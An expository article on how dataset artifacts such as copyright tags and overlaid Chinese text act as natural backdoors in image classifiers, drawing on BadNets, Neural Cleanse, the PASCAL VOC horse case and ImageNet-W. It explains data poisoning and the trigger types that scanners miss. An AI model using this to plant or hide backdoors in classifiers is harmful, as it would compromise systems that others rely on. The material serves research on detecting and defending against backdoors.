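# Dataset artifacts and spurious shortcuts that act as unintended backdoors in image classifiers

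## Shortcuts, backdoors and trigger scanners

An image classifier has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary pictures but assigns one particular class whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. The term comes from computer security, and most research on backdoors assumes that an attacker planted them. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stamped a yellow sticker onto training pictures of stop signs and relabelled those pictures as speed-limit signs. The resulting model classified nine in ten stop signs with such a sticker as speed-limit signs. Ordinary training can produce something very similar without an attacker. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) pasted a copyright tag onto a photograph of a car, and a classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse", because some of the horse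 pictures in its training data carried such tags. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures came from an automatic crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, and many of the horse pictures already had a copyright watermark.

The sticker and the tag have the same kind of effect on how the model classifies a new image. They differ in how they got into the training data, which someone who has only the finished model cannot look up. The tag is an artifact, a feature of the images that comes from how people made or collected the data rather than from the object to be recognised. Captions, backgrounds and companion objects can also be artifacts.

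### How a classifier picks up a shortcut

A classifier is a function $f_\Theta$ that takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. $\Theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which in a neural network for images can run to millions of numbers, and training is the search for good values. The developer supplies $S$ images $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$, and the training algorithm looks for the parameters that make the total error smallest:

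$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\Theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the correct label. After training, the developer measures accuracy on labelled images that were held back.

That sum contains no description of a horse or a stop sign, so any feature that correlates with a label can lower the loss, whatever the reason for the correlation. If the correlation comes from how the data were collected and not from the object itself, it is spurious, and a decision rule that relies on it is a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data resembling the training data but fail on data that differ systematically.

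To illustrate the definition, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task, since the pictures can be classified by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than chance when the stars and moons appeared in other places.

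Accuracy on held-back images could not have exposed the problem. Developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so an artifact common in the training images is just as common in the test images, and a rule that exploits it scores well on both. The standard example is a model that recognises cows on grassland but misses them on a beach. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets do not remove such opportunities for shortcuts, and that the type of model matters as well as the data. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images at the time, could not have taken the star-and-moon shortcut because its design prevents it from using position in that way.

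### How an attacker plants a trigger

An attacker who trains a model for a customer needs it to be accurate on the customer's own test images, or the customer will reject it, and to give the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. An attacker who could choose the model's design could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Gu and colleagues assumed that the customer fixes the design, so one ordinary network has to do both jobs. They poisoned the training set by copying a random share of the training images, stamping the trigger on the copies and giving them the label that the attacker wants. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the network as usual.

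The stamping itself is a weighted average of two pictures, taken pixel by pixel:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot d$$

In this formula, $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the stamped one, and $\odot$ means multiplication of matching pixels. The pattern $d$ contains the trigger's colours. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets where the pattern goes and how strongly it shows. Where $m$ is 0 the original pixel stays, and where $m$ is 1 the pattern replaces it. A sticker's mask is 1 inside a small square and 0 everywhere else. Values between 0 and 1 give a translucent overlay. For example, with $m = 0.2$, a pixel of brightness 100 under a pattern pixel of brightness 200 becomes 120. The formula also describes innocent additions to an image, such as a photographer's watermark.

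The class to which the trigger moves an image is the target class, and the image's true class is the victim class. Some triggers work on images of every other class (a universal attack), others only on a single victim class (a label-specific attack). The usual measure of strength is the attack success rate. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey, write it as the probability that the model assigns a stamped test image to the target class:

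$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(x') = y_t\big]$$

It is best to count only images from classes other than the target. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a trigger that does nothing would score about 10% on an accurate model, because a tenth of the test images already belong to the target class.

Gu and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ordered pairs of a true digit and a false one. At most 0.09% of the digits with the trigger failed to get the false label, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In the road-sign experiment, the model labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note was added. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned model. Accuracy on genuine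 speed-limit signs fell more, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a customer who checked only the average would have had little reason for suspicion. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues made sure that the bottom right corner was dark in every clean image, so that the trigger would never appear by accident. A trigger of that kind is absent from the customer's test images, unlike an artifact such as the copyright tag, which appears in them and helps the model classify them correctly.

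Changing the labels, as Gu and colleagues did, is called dirty-label poisoning. It leaves visibly mislabeled images in the training set, such as stop signs marked as speed limits. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only correctly labeled images, and the labels remain correct. Someone inspecting such a dataset would find no wrong labels, only a pattern that tends to occur with one class. Many dataset artifacts also fit this description.

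### Searching a model for its trigger

Organisations often get their models from outside suppliers and never see the training data. They can use a scanner, a tool that examines a finished model and reports whether it seems to contain a backdoor. Many scanners rely on trigger inversion, an optimisation that works backwards from the model to a trigger. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a research programme on backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds.

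Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, set out the version on which most later ones build. The user needs the model and a set $X$ of clean images, and starts by picking one class $y_t$ as the suspected target. The search begins with some mask and pattern, stamps them on the clean images by the formula above, and looks at the model's answers. It then adjusts $m$ and $d$ step by step to make the following quantity as small as possible:

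$$\min_{m,\,d}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\; f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot d)\big) + \lambda\, |m| \qquad \text{for } x \in X$$

The first term is a classification loss, which is small when the model assigns the stamped images to $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask values, so it grows with the size of the trigger. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and Wang and colleagues kept adjusting it during the search so that the trigger made the model assign more than 99% of the clean images to $y_t$. Unlike training, inversion keeps the model's parameters fixed and searches for an image pattern that fits them.

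Without the penalty on size, the search would succeed for every class in every model, because one can always cover a picture with something that really belongs to the target class. *BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of pasting a cat over an image, which makes a model correctly classify almost any image as "cat". A trigger is suspicious when it is too small to depict anything.

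The size at which a trigger becomes suspicious depends on the model, so Wang and colleagues repeat the search for every class and look for a trigger that is unusually small compared with the others. They calculate an anomaly index by dividing the distance between a trigger's size and the median size by the typical distance, and they flag a small trigger if its index is above 2. All six models with planted backdoors scored above 3, while the clean versions of the same models scored below 2.

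The same experiments also showed that the recovered trigger need not look like the planted one. In a model that recognised 65 faces, the planted trigger was a white square of 24 by 24 pixels, giving a mask size of 576, but the search recovered a working trigger of size 171. It found the smallest pattern that produced the effect, which is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about the training images. In another model, which recognised 1,283 faces, the test correctly flagged the class that the experimenters had attacked, but it also flagged 23 classes that they had not. Wang and colleagues regard these extra alarms as useful warnings because images really are easier to push into those 23 classes than into the rest. That seems right, and it also means that a class can have a small trigger even if nobody attacked it.

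The method can also miss real backdoors. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) point out in *UNICORN* that most inversion methods look for a small, fixed patch of pixels, and so have trouble with triggers such as a colour filter or a slight warping of the whole image. Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on sets of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where random guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was 0.88 for universal patches, 0.65 for a warping trigger and 0.53 for patches that affected a single victim class. For the warping trigger, the recovered pattern was too large to distinguish from the target class's natural features.

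### Behaviour and origin

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a backdoor purely by what the model does. Let $g$ be a transformation of images, such as the stamping of a patch. The model has a backdoor if there is a $g$ for which three conditions hold. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs. The one transformation $g$ moves most images of the victim class to the target class. And a person's reading of the image stays the same after the transformation. In symbols, with $f^{(h)}$ for the judgement of a person:

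$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\big] \le \eta, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \text{ of class } y_v}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g(x)), y_t)\big] \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f^{(h)}(g(x)), f^{(h)}(x))\big] \le \gamma$$

The second condition excludes ordinary adversarial examples, in which a change computed for one image has no effect on others. It also means that getting one car classified as a horse does not make the tag a backdoor, since the tag would have to work on most cars. The third condition excludes the pasted cat but allows visible triggers, because a person who notices a sticker on a stop sign still sees a stop sign.

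The three thresholds $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ only have to be "small", so there is no sharp line between a backdoor and a shortcut of moderate strength. Because the human judgment $f^{(h)}$ isn't available to a scanner, Tao and colleagues replace it with a limit on a measured distance between the original and altered images. For patches, this distance is the number of altered pixels. Replacing the meadow behind a cow with a beach changes most of the pixels, but a human still sees a cow. A background can therefore satisfy the definition based on human judgment and still fall outside a search for small patches.

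None of the three conditions refers to an attacker. Tao and colleagues left the attacker out deliberately, following software security, where a flaw counts as a vulnerability whether a programmer planted it or made a mistake. They call a backdoor "injected" if it exists because someone maliciously tampered with the training data or procedure, and "natural" if it occurs in a model produced by standard training on clean data. These terms describe how a backdoor arose, and two models with different histories can behave identically on every image. Tao and colleagues report 315 natural backdoors in 56 models they downloaded.

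Not everyone uses "backdoor" this way. Wang and colleagues state that a backdoor has to be injected, which would make "natural backdoor" a contradiction in terms, and *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still includes an attacker's choice of target label in its formal definition. Reese and colleagues use both senses. They introduce trojans, their word for backdoors, as malicious and intentional, but then describe "natural" ones that arise when a model learns a shortcut such as grass for cows. In their view, this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The behavioural definition is more useful for anyone with a scanner, because a scanner can test behaviour, but its inputs, a model and some clean images, include no record of who handled the training data.

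"Natural" also covers more than artifacts. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which covers models that process program code, uses the term only for triggers that stem from training data features the model has learned as shortcuts. Tao and colleagues require only that the training was clean. They name the dataset's composition as the main cause, followed by the model's architecture and the learning procedure, so some of the triggers they count may not correspond to anything a person could point to in the training images. A small trigger in an unpoisoned model therefore doesn't prove that the data contains a watermark or a caption.

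An attacker can use a natural trigger just as effectively as a planted one, without having to plant it. The model's owner has more reason to care which kind it is. If someone planted the backdoor, they had access to the data or the training process, and anything else from the same supplier is suspect. If it came from a dataset artifact, there is no culprit, and the remedy is better data. A scanner can raise an alarm in either case, and it remains unclear whether examining the model, its training images or their history can distinguish the two.

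## The copyright tag on PASCAL VOC's horse pictures

The horse pictures with the copyright tag belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labeled with 20 kinds of object. It was for years a standard benchmark for image recognition. The tags went unnoticed until Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016) described them in *Analyzing Classifiers*, a comparison of two types of classifier. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same two classifiers in the experiment with the car. They found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures, in both the training and test sets. The tagged pictures came from the same horse-themed image repository.

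### Which classifier used the tag

The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, relied on the tag, but the neural network did not. The Fisher vector classifier converts a picture to grey, computes many small descriptors of local edge patterns, and compares them with 256 typical patterns learned from the training images. This produces a long list of numbers, the Fisher vector, which a linear classifier weights and adds to get a score. The list has separate entries for eight areas: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters. A tag that is always at the bottom left therefore changes the same few groups of entries. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this division made the model more likely to rely on those entries.

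The other classifier was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset, and then fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC. ImageNet has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel", so the network probably had good features for horses before fine-tuning.

The benchmark scores did not reveal the difference. The usual measure on PASCAL VOC is average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the pictures that contain an object above those that do not. Over all 20 classes, the network scored 72.1% and the Fisher vector classifier 60.0%, but for horses their scores were nearly equal, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

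Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output barely changed. In the opposite test, they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier consists of 20 separate yes-or-no detectors, one for each class, and the paper's appendix reports that the horse detector's output changed from no to yes when the tag was added.

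These results come from individual example pictures, and the paper doesn't report how many horses the classifier missed without the tag or how many cars it labeled as horses with it. The car was also shown in a meadow. If grass is common in horse pictures, the background may have brought the car's horse score close to the detector's threshold before the tag was added. Adding the tag still changed the result, but it might not have done so for a car in a street.

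### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

What drew attention to the corner was a heatmap, an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to a prediction. Lapuschkin and colleagues computed their heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation. The method takes the classifier's score for one class, $f(x)$, and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

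Here $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$. A positive value counts as evidence for the class and a negative value as evidence against it.

In a neural network, the method works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Suppose that neuron $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$. When the network processed the picture, each neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed some amount $z_{ij}$ to neuron $j$, typically its own activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The method hands $R_j$ down in proportion to these contributions, and each lower neuron adds up what it gets from all the neurons above it:

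$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

For example, a neuron with relevance 8 might receive contributions of 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. The three neurons below it then get relevances of 6, 4 and −2, which still add up to 8.

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. One common remedy, the ε-rule, adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. Another, the αβ-rule, divides the relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, with a fixed weight for each. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the αβ-rule for the network and the ε-rule for the Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier has no connections down to single pixels, so they spread the relevance of each descriptor evenly over the patch of pixels it describes, which makes the classifier's heatmaps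 coarser than the network's.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had checked in 2016 that such heatmaps help identify the regions that affect the Fisher vector classifier's score. They replaced regions of a picture with random noise, and the score fell faster when they started with the most relevant region and worked down than when they replaced regions in random order.

The Fisher vector classifier's heatmap for the tagged horse photograph was brightest on the tag in the bottom left corner, while the network's was brightest on the horse and its rider. When the researchers removed the tag, the bright spot disappeared. The classifier's average heatmap over many horse pictures was also bright in that corner, so this photograph was not unusual.

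Someone had to look at the right pictures to find this. The 2016 paper also measured how much each classifier used an object's surroundings, by dividing the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. For the Fisher vector classifier, the ratio was 1.08 for boats, because the model relied on the water, but only about 0.4 for horses. Several classes without any known tag had higher ratios than horses, so the ratio would have been a poor substitute for looking at the pictures.

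### Grouping the heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis in the 2019 paper as a way to search a whole dataset without looking at every heatmap. It computes a heatmap for each picture of a class, shrinks each one to a small grid (20 by 20 in their main analysis), and looks for groups of similar heatmaps. Pictures that the model classifies by the same rule should have relevance in similar places.

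To find the groups, the method links each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. A matrix $W$ records the links, with $w_{ij} = 1$ if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each heatmap, and the analysis uses the matrix $L = D - W$, or in practice a rescaled version of it. For any list $v$ that assigns a number to each heatmap,

$$v^\top L\, v = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

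This sum is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps fall into three groups with no links between them, each group can have its own number, and $L$ has exactly three eigenvalues equal to zero. Real groups usually have a few links between them, which makes those eigenvalues small instead of zero. The position of a sudden jump in the sorted eigenvalues therefore indicates how many groups there are.

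For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the jumps came after the third and fourth eigenvalues. In one of the four groups, the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another it lay on hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two groups contained tagged pictures, one group in portrait format and the other in landscape. Neither the photographs nor the network's heatmaps split up this way, so grouping the photographs by appearance would not have revealed the tag.

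The procedure is only partly automatic. The algorithm groups the pictures, but a person has to decide that a rider is an acceptable reason to answer "horse" and a copyright tag is not. Spectral relevance analysis did find an artifact that the researchers had missed when they earlier went through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled the missing strips by repeating the pixels at the picture's edge. On a photograph of an aeroplane in flight, this often produces a plain blue band. The analysis separated out a group of aeroplane pictures with strong relevance on these bands. The network that ignored the copyright tag had thus picked up a different artifact, which came from the preparation of the images and not from the photographers.

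Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran a larger test than the one on the sports car. They made the pictures square in other ways, by mirroring the content, cropping, or adding strips of sky blue, a random colour or random noise. Every alternative lowered the average aeroplane score of the aeroplane pictures, and noise lowered it most. They then did the same with the pictures that contained no aeroplane, about 3,800 in landscape and 900 in portrait format. Plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, more at the top and bottom than at the sides. The paper reports changes in the score but not how many pictures crossed the threshold, so the attack success rate is unknown.

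### A watermark that lights up regardless

The horse case became a standard argument for heatmaps, and later work extended the method to ImageNet. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) question this argument in *Feature salience*. They ask whether a heatmap that is bright on a watermark shows that the model learned to use the watermark, or whether the watermark would be bright anyway.

They took 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, a watermark consisting of a translucent logo with text appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a strong clue to the class. In the balanced version it appeared on half of each class, and the third version had no watermark. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version, using five data splits and five random starting points.

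Clark and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by measuring their AUROC on the other versions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Watermark in training | Tested on confounded data | Tested on balanced data | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
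| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' scores fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, because they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well everywhere, so they had not learned to rely on the watermark.

Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five methods, including relevance propagation with the ε-rule and the αβ-rule. They measured how bright the watermark was by comparing the average importance of its pixels with the average over the whole picture:

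$$\mathrm{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean importance of the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean importance of all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means a watermark pixel got twice the importance of the average pixel. If heatmaps reveal shortcuts, the value should be high for the confounded networks and clearly lower for the others. Under the αβ-rule, the average for watermarked dogs was 1.94 for the confounded networks, 1.62 for the balanced ones and 2.87 for the networks trained without watermarks. The same area without the watermark scored close to 1 throughout. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no trained model, gave 1.58.

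Across all the pictures and training sets, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the training data was confounded or balanced explained 2% or 3%. This small effect of the training data was statistically very clear and always went in the expected direction, but someone looking at a single heatmap could hardly detect it.

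Part of the reason is how relevance propagation is calculated. At the lowest layer, a pixel's contribution $z_{ij}$ is its value multiplied by a weight, so a pixel with the value 0 contributes nothing and gets no relevance under the ε-rule, however much its darkness matters to the answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues had encountered this problem with video games, where a black background would have received no relevance, and had used another rule for the lowest layer. Clark and colleagues demonstrated the effect by reversing the brightness encoding, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The pictures looked the same, and networks trained on them learned the shortcut just as before. But under the ε-rule, the watermark now made its area less important instead of more. The αβ-rule still highlighted the watermark, apparently because of its sharp edges.

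Clark and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps mostly reflect how conspicuous something is in the picture, and hardly reflect what the model has learned about it. They also mention that a model can make good use of a watermark that carries no information about the class, by subtracting the watermark's effect from the part of the animal it covers. A watermark that is bright in the heatmap would then accurately reflect the model's calculation without being evidence of a shortcut.

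### What this leaves of the horse case

The experiment does not show that the 2019 heatmaps were wrong. Clark and colleagues describe the horse case as telling horses from cars, but the classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector model with 20 detectors, and they tested only one design of small network. The brightness effect does not carry over directly, because the Fisher vector classifier works with edge patterns and its heatmaps spread relevance evenly within each patch. Clark and colleagues also discarded the sign of the importance values before averaging, so a watermark that counts for "dog" in every picture can look the same as one that counts for "dog" in some and "cat" in others. Signed heatmaps might therefore separate the confounded networks from the balanced ones better than theirs did.

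In the bottom row of the table, the networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when it appeared, and worst when most of the dogs had it. This suggests that the unfamiliar logo pushed pictures towards "cat". If so, the high importance of the watermark in those networks was partly accurate, since it affected their answers even though they had learned nothing about it.

The 2019 results also include two observations that conspicuousness alone does not explain well. The first is that both classifiers received the same photograph with the tag visible, but only the Fisher vector heatmap highlighted it. This comparison is imperfect because the two heatmaps were produced with different rules and the network received a smaller version of the picture. The second is the plain band on the aeroplane pictures, which an edge filter would leave almost blank.

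Even so, a bright tag in a heatmap is much weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seemed in 2019. Clark and colleagues found that watermarks appeared bright in heatmaps both for networks that used them as a shortcut and for networks that did not. Spectral relevance analysis has the same problem because it groups heatmaps, so pictures with the same conspicuous logo could form a group whether or not the logo helps the model decide. Heatmaps are still useful for finding possible shortcuts, as they were with the aeroplane borders, provided that someone then tests each one in another way.

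The insertion test does not depend on heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from the horse picture, added it to the car picture, and checked how the classifier's outputs changed. Nothing in the 2026 experiment casts doubt on those outputs. Clark and colleagues rely on the same kind of evidence themselves. They know that their confounded networks had learned the shortcut because accuracy dropped when they moved the watermark to other pictures.

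Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared tagged and untagged horse pictures across the whole test set. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the network. This comparison is weaker evidence than an insertion test, because tagged pictures may differ from untagged ones in other ways. In the researchers' own example of this problem, both classifiers seemed to do better on pictures with hurdles, but those pictures often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse rather than the hurdle. That correction relies on heatmaps, so it is now less secure as well. Pasting hurdles into other pictures, or painting them out, would be a better check.

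If a model's answer changes when someone pastes in a logo, that does not prove the logo was in its training set, because the watermark affected networks whose training data had never contained it. For the horses, the evidence that the model learned the tag in training comes from the dataset, where the tag is distinctive of that class.

The size of the effect is still unknown, so it is unclear whether it is strong enough to count as a backdoor. A fuller test would paste the tag onto every test picture without a horse and count how many the horse detector labels as horses, which would give the tag's attack success rate. Repeating this with other text of the same size and contrast in the same bottom-left corner would separate the effect of this particular tag from that of any text there.

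## Watermarks and overlaid text in ImageNet

Many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class have a line of Chinese characters across the middle, an artifact much like the copyright tag on the horse pictures. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, read the characters as the names of carton factories or of people to contact there. They suspect that the correlation between the watermark and cartons came from the web, where the pictures were collected. They also put a similar watermark on every picture in ImageNet's validation set and measured how the predictions changed, a test that is missing for the horses.

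The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, more than a million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, 50 for each class. None of the 50 validation cartons has the watermark, so the carton shortcut, unlike the horses' tag, cannot raise a model's score on the benchmark. ResNet-50, a convolutional network that was long a standard choice, recognises 48% of the validation cartons, against 76% of all validation pictures. The missing watermark may explain part of this gap, but a plain box may also be hard to recognise for other reasons.

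### Searching 1,000 classes for artifacts

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues searched ImageNet with an extended version of spectral relevance analysis, the method that groups a class's heatmaps. They studied VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014. Reading the number of groups off each class's eigenvalues takes too long for 1,000 classes, so they gave each class a score instead. They split the class's heatmaps into groups in several ways, compared the distance between the groups with the spread inside them for each split, and averaged the results. The score is high if the network seems to use clearly different evidence for different pictures of the same class.

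They then inspected 103 classes by eye: the 20 with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 picked at random. Within the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes had an artifact. In the other two sets it was little better than guessing, and artifacts occasionally appeared even in the lowest-scoring classes. High scores could also have causes other than artifacts. In "swimming trunks", the two most distinct groups were ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and the suspicious group, in which every picture showed a man's upper body, came third.

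Anders and colleagues found many kinds of artifact in ImageNet, but they give no total for the affected images or classes, so their search doesn't show how common the artifacts are. Some mountain bike pictures have a distinctive grey border. Many laptop pictures show the same computer-drawn lid with different designs printed on it. Pictures of stoles often include a mannequin's head, and some garbage trucks have a watermark in the bottom left corner.

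The carton pictures have two artifacts, Chinese characters in the centre and a small watermark in Latin letters at the bottom right. The Latin watermark comes from the trading site Alibaba and also occurs in many other classes. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes the corner text as a domain name or a timestamp and says the Chinese watermarks also occur in several other classes.

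### A watermark on every validation picture

The watermark in Li and colleagues' test set, ImageNet-W, is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in half-transparent white. In the stamping formula, the mask $m$ is about 0.5 on the strokes and 0 elsewhere, so the picture remains easy for a person to recognise. Each of the six characters is 36 pixels wide in a 224-pixel-wide picture, so the line runs almost from edge to edge.

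With this watermark, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. Across all the models Li and colleagues tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 percentage points. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) cite this figure as 10.6% in *Mark My Words*. The results differed greatly between types of model. The table gives drops and rises in percentage points, and "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches.

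| Model | Training | Accuracy without watermark | Drop with watermark | Rise in mean "carton" probability | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 76.1% | 26.7 | 7.56 | 40 |
| RegNet (convolutional) | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | 14.1 | 3.74 | 32 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 8.7 | 1.20 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet labels | 79.6% | 6.2 | 0.82 | 34 |
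| MAE, ViT-H/14 | ImageNet pictures, then labels | 86.9% | 3.5 | 0.43 | 30 |
| SWAG, ViT-H/14 | 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then ImageNet labels | 88.5% | 3.1 | 0.35 | 18 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Web pictures with captions | 76.5% | 4.4 | 0.01 | 12 |
| CLIP, ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B, web pictures with captions | 77.9% | 3.6 | 0.03 | 16 |

These models all date from 2022 or earlier, so the numbers don't measure current systems. Of the models tested, the convolutional networks were the most vulnerable, and the larger transformers lost only a few points. Every model still recognised more cartons with the watermark than without it. There are only 50 carton images, so each one counts for two percentage points, and CLIP's 12-point rise comes from six images.

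The study's closest measure to an attack success rate is the mean "carton" probability, which is averaged over all 50,000 pictures and does not count how many the model labels as cartons. For ResNet-50, this mean rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%, so at most about 15% of the pictures can have a "carton" probability of one half or more. The model can label a picture as a carton at a lower probability, so 15% is not a strict limit on the share labelled as cartons, but that share is almost certainly far below what a planted trigger achieves.

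Most of the new mistakes seem to have gone to classes other than "carton". ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points of accuracy, while its average "carton" probability rose by less than 8 points. The difference is proportionally even larger for the transformers. One possible reason is that any line of text across the middle hides part of the object and makes it harder to recognise.

Li and colleagues checked this by repeating the test on ResNet-50 with other text:

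| Text in the watermark | Drop in accuracy | Rise in accuracy on cartons |
|---|---|---|
| "Shortcut" three times in Chinese | 26.6 | 40 |
| The numbers one to six in Chinese | 6.1 | 22 |
| "Shortcut" twice in Korean | 12.3 | 34 |
| "Shortcut" in Japanese | 2.7 | 18 |
| "Shortcut" in English | 6.4 | 8 |
| The letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |

Overlaying English text lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and overlaying the Chinese word for "shortcut" lowered it by over 20 points more. Some of this difference may arise because Chinese characters with many strokes cover more of the picture than thin Latin letters do. The carton images are better evidence of a shortcut, because accuracy on them rose even though hiding part of a carton should make it harder to recognise. It rose most with dense characters that resemble those in the training pictures.

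Li and colleagues conclude that the presence of a watermark matters and not its content. The meaning of the text does not seem to matter, since ResNet-50 responds to the word "shortcut" even though the training watermarks contain names. But its shape matters somewhat, because six simple Chinese numerals produced about half the effect on cartons and less than a quarter of the drop in accuracy.

### Which classes respond to which script

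If most of the new mistakes are not predictions of "carton", other classes may also respond to the watermark. Bykov and colleagues looked for such classes in 20 networks pretrained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to BEiT, a transformer from 2021, so these results are also dated. They started with 1,000 sample pictures from ImageNet and removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, which are too few to estimate how common the watermark is. They then made four altered copies of each remaining picture, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. The added text was a random string of seven symbols in a random place, which rules out a response to one particular word or position.

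For each class, they compared the network's raw output, before its conversion into a probability, on pictures with and without the text. They summarised the comparison as an AUROC, which here is the probability that a picture with text gets a higher output for the class than a picture without it. A value near 0 also shows a strong response, but in the other direction: the output goes down when text appears. They therefore measured sensitivity as

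$$d = \max(A,\; 1 - A)$$

where $A$ is the AUROC. An output with an AUROC of 0.1 is as sensitive as one with 0.9.

Chinese characters produced much higher scores than the other three scripts. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly every network had some outputs highly sensitive to Chinese characters, including 285 of the 1,000 outputs in GoogLeNet. Bykov and colleagues also found classes whose outputs consistently fell when Chinese characters appeared, an effect they did not find with the other scripts.

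An output can have a high AUROC even if the text doesn't change the network's prediction. Suppose that Chinese characters raise the "broom" output from about 1 to about 5 in every picture. Its AUROC will be close to 1, but a picture with a "dog" output of 15 will still be classified as a dog. So the 285 sensitive outputs in GoogLeNet can't be counted as 285 backdoors. They do help explain how a watermark can lower accuracy without making the network classify every picture as a carton. The watermark raises some outputs and lowers others, which can change the prediction when the top outputs are close.

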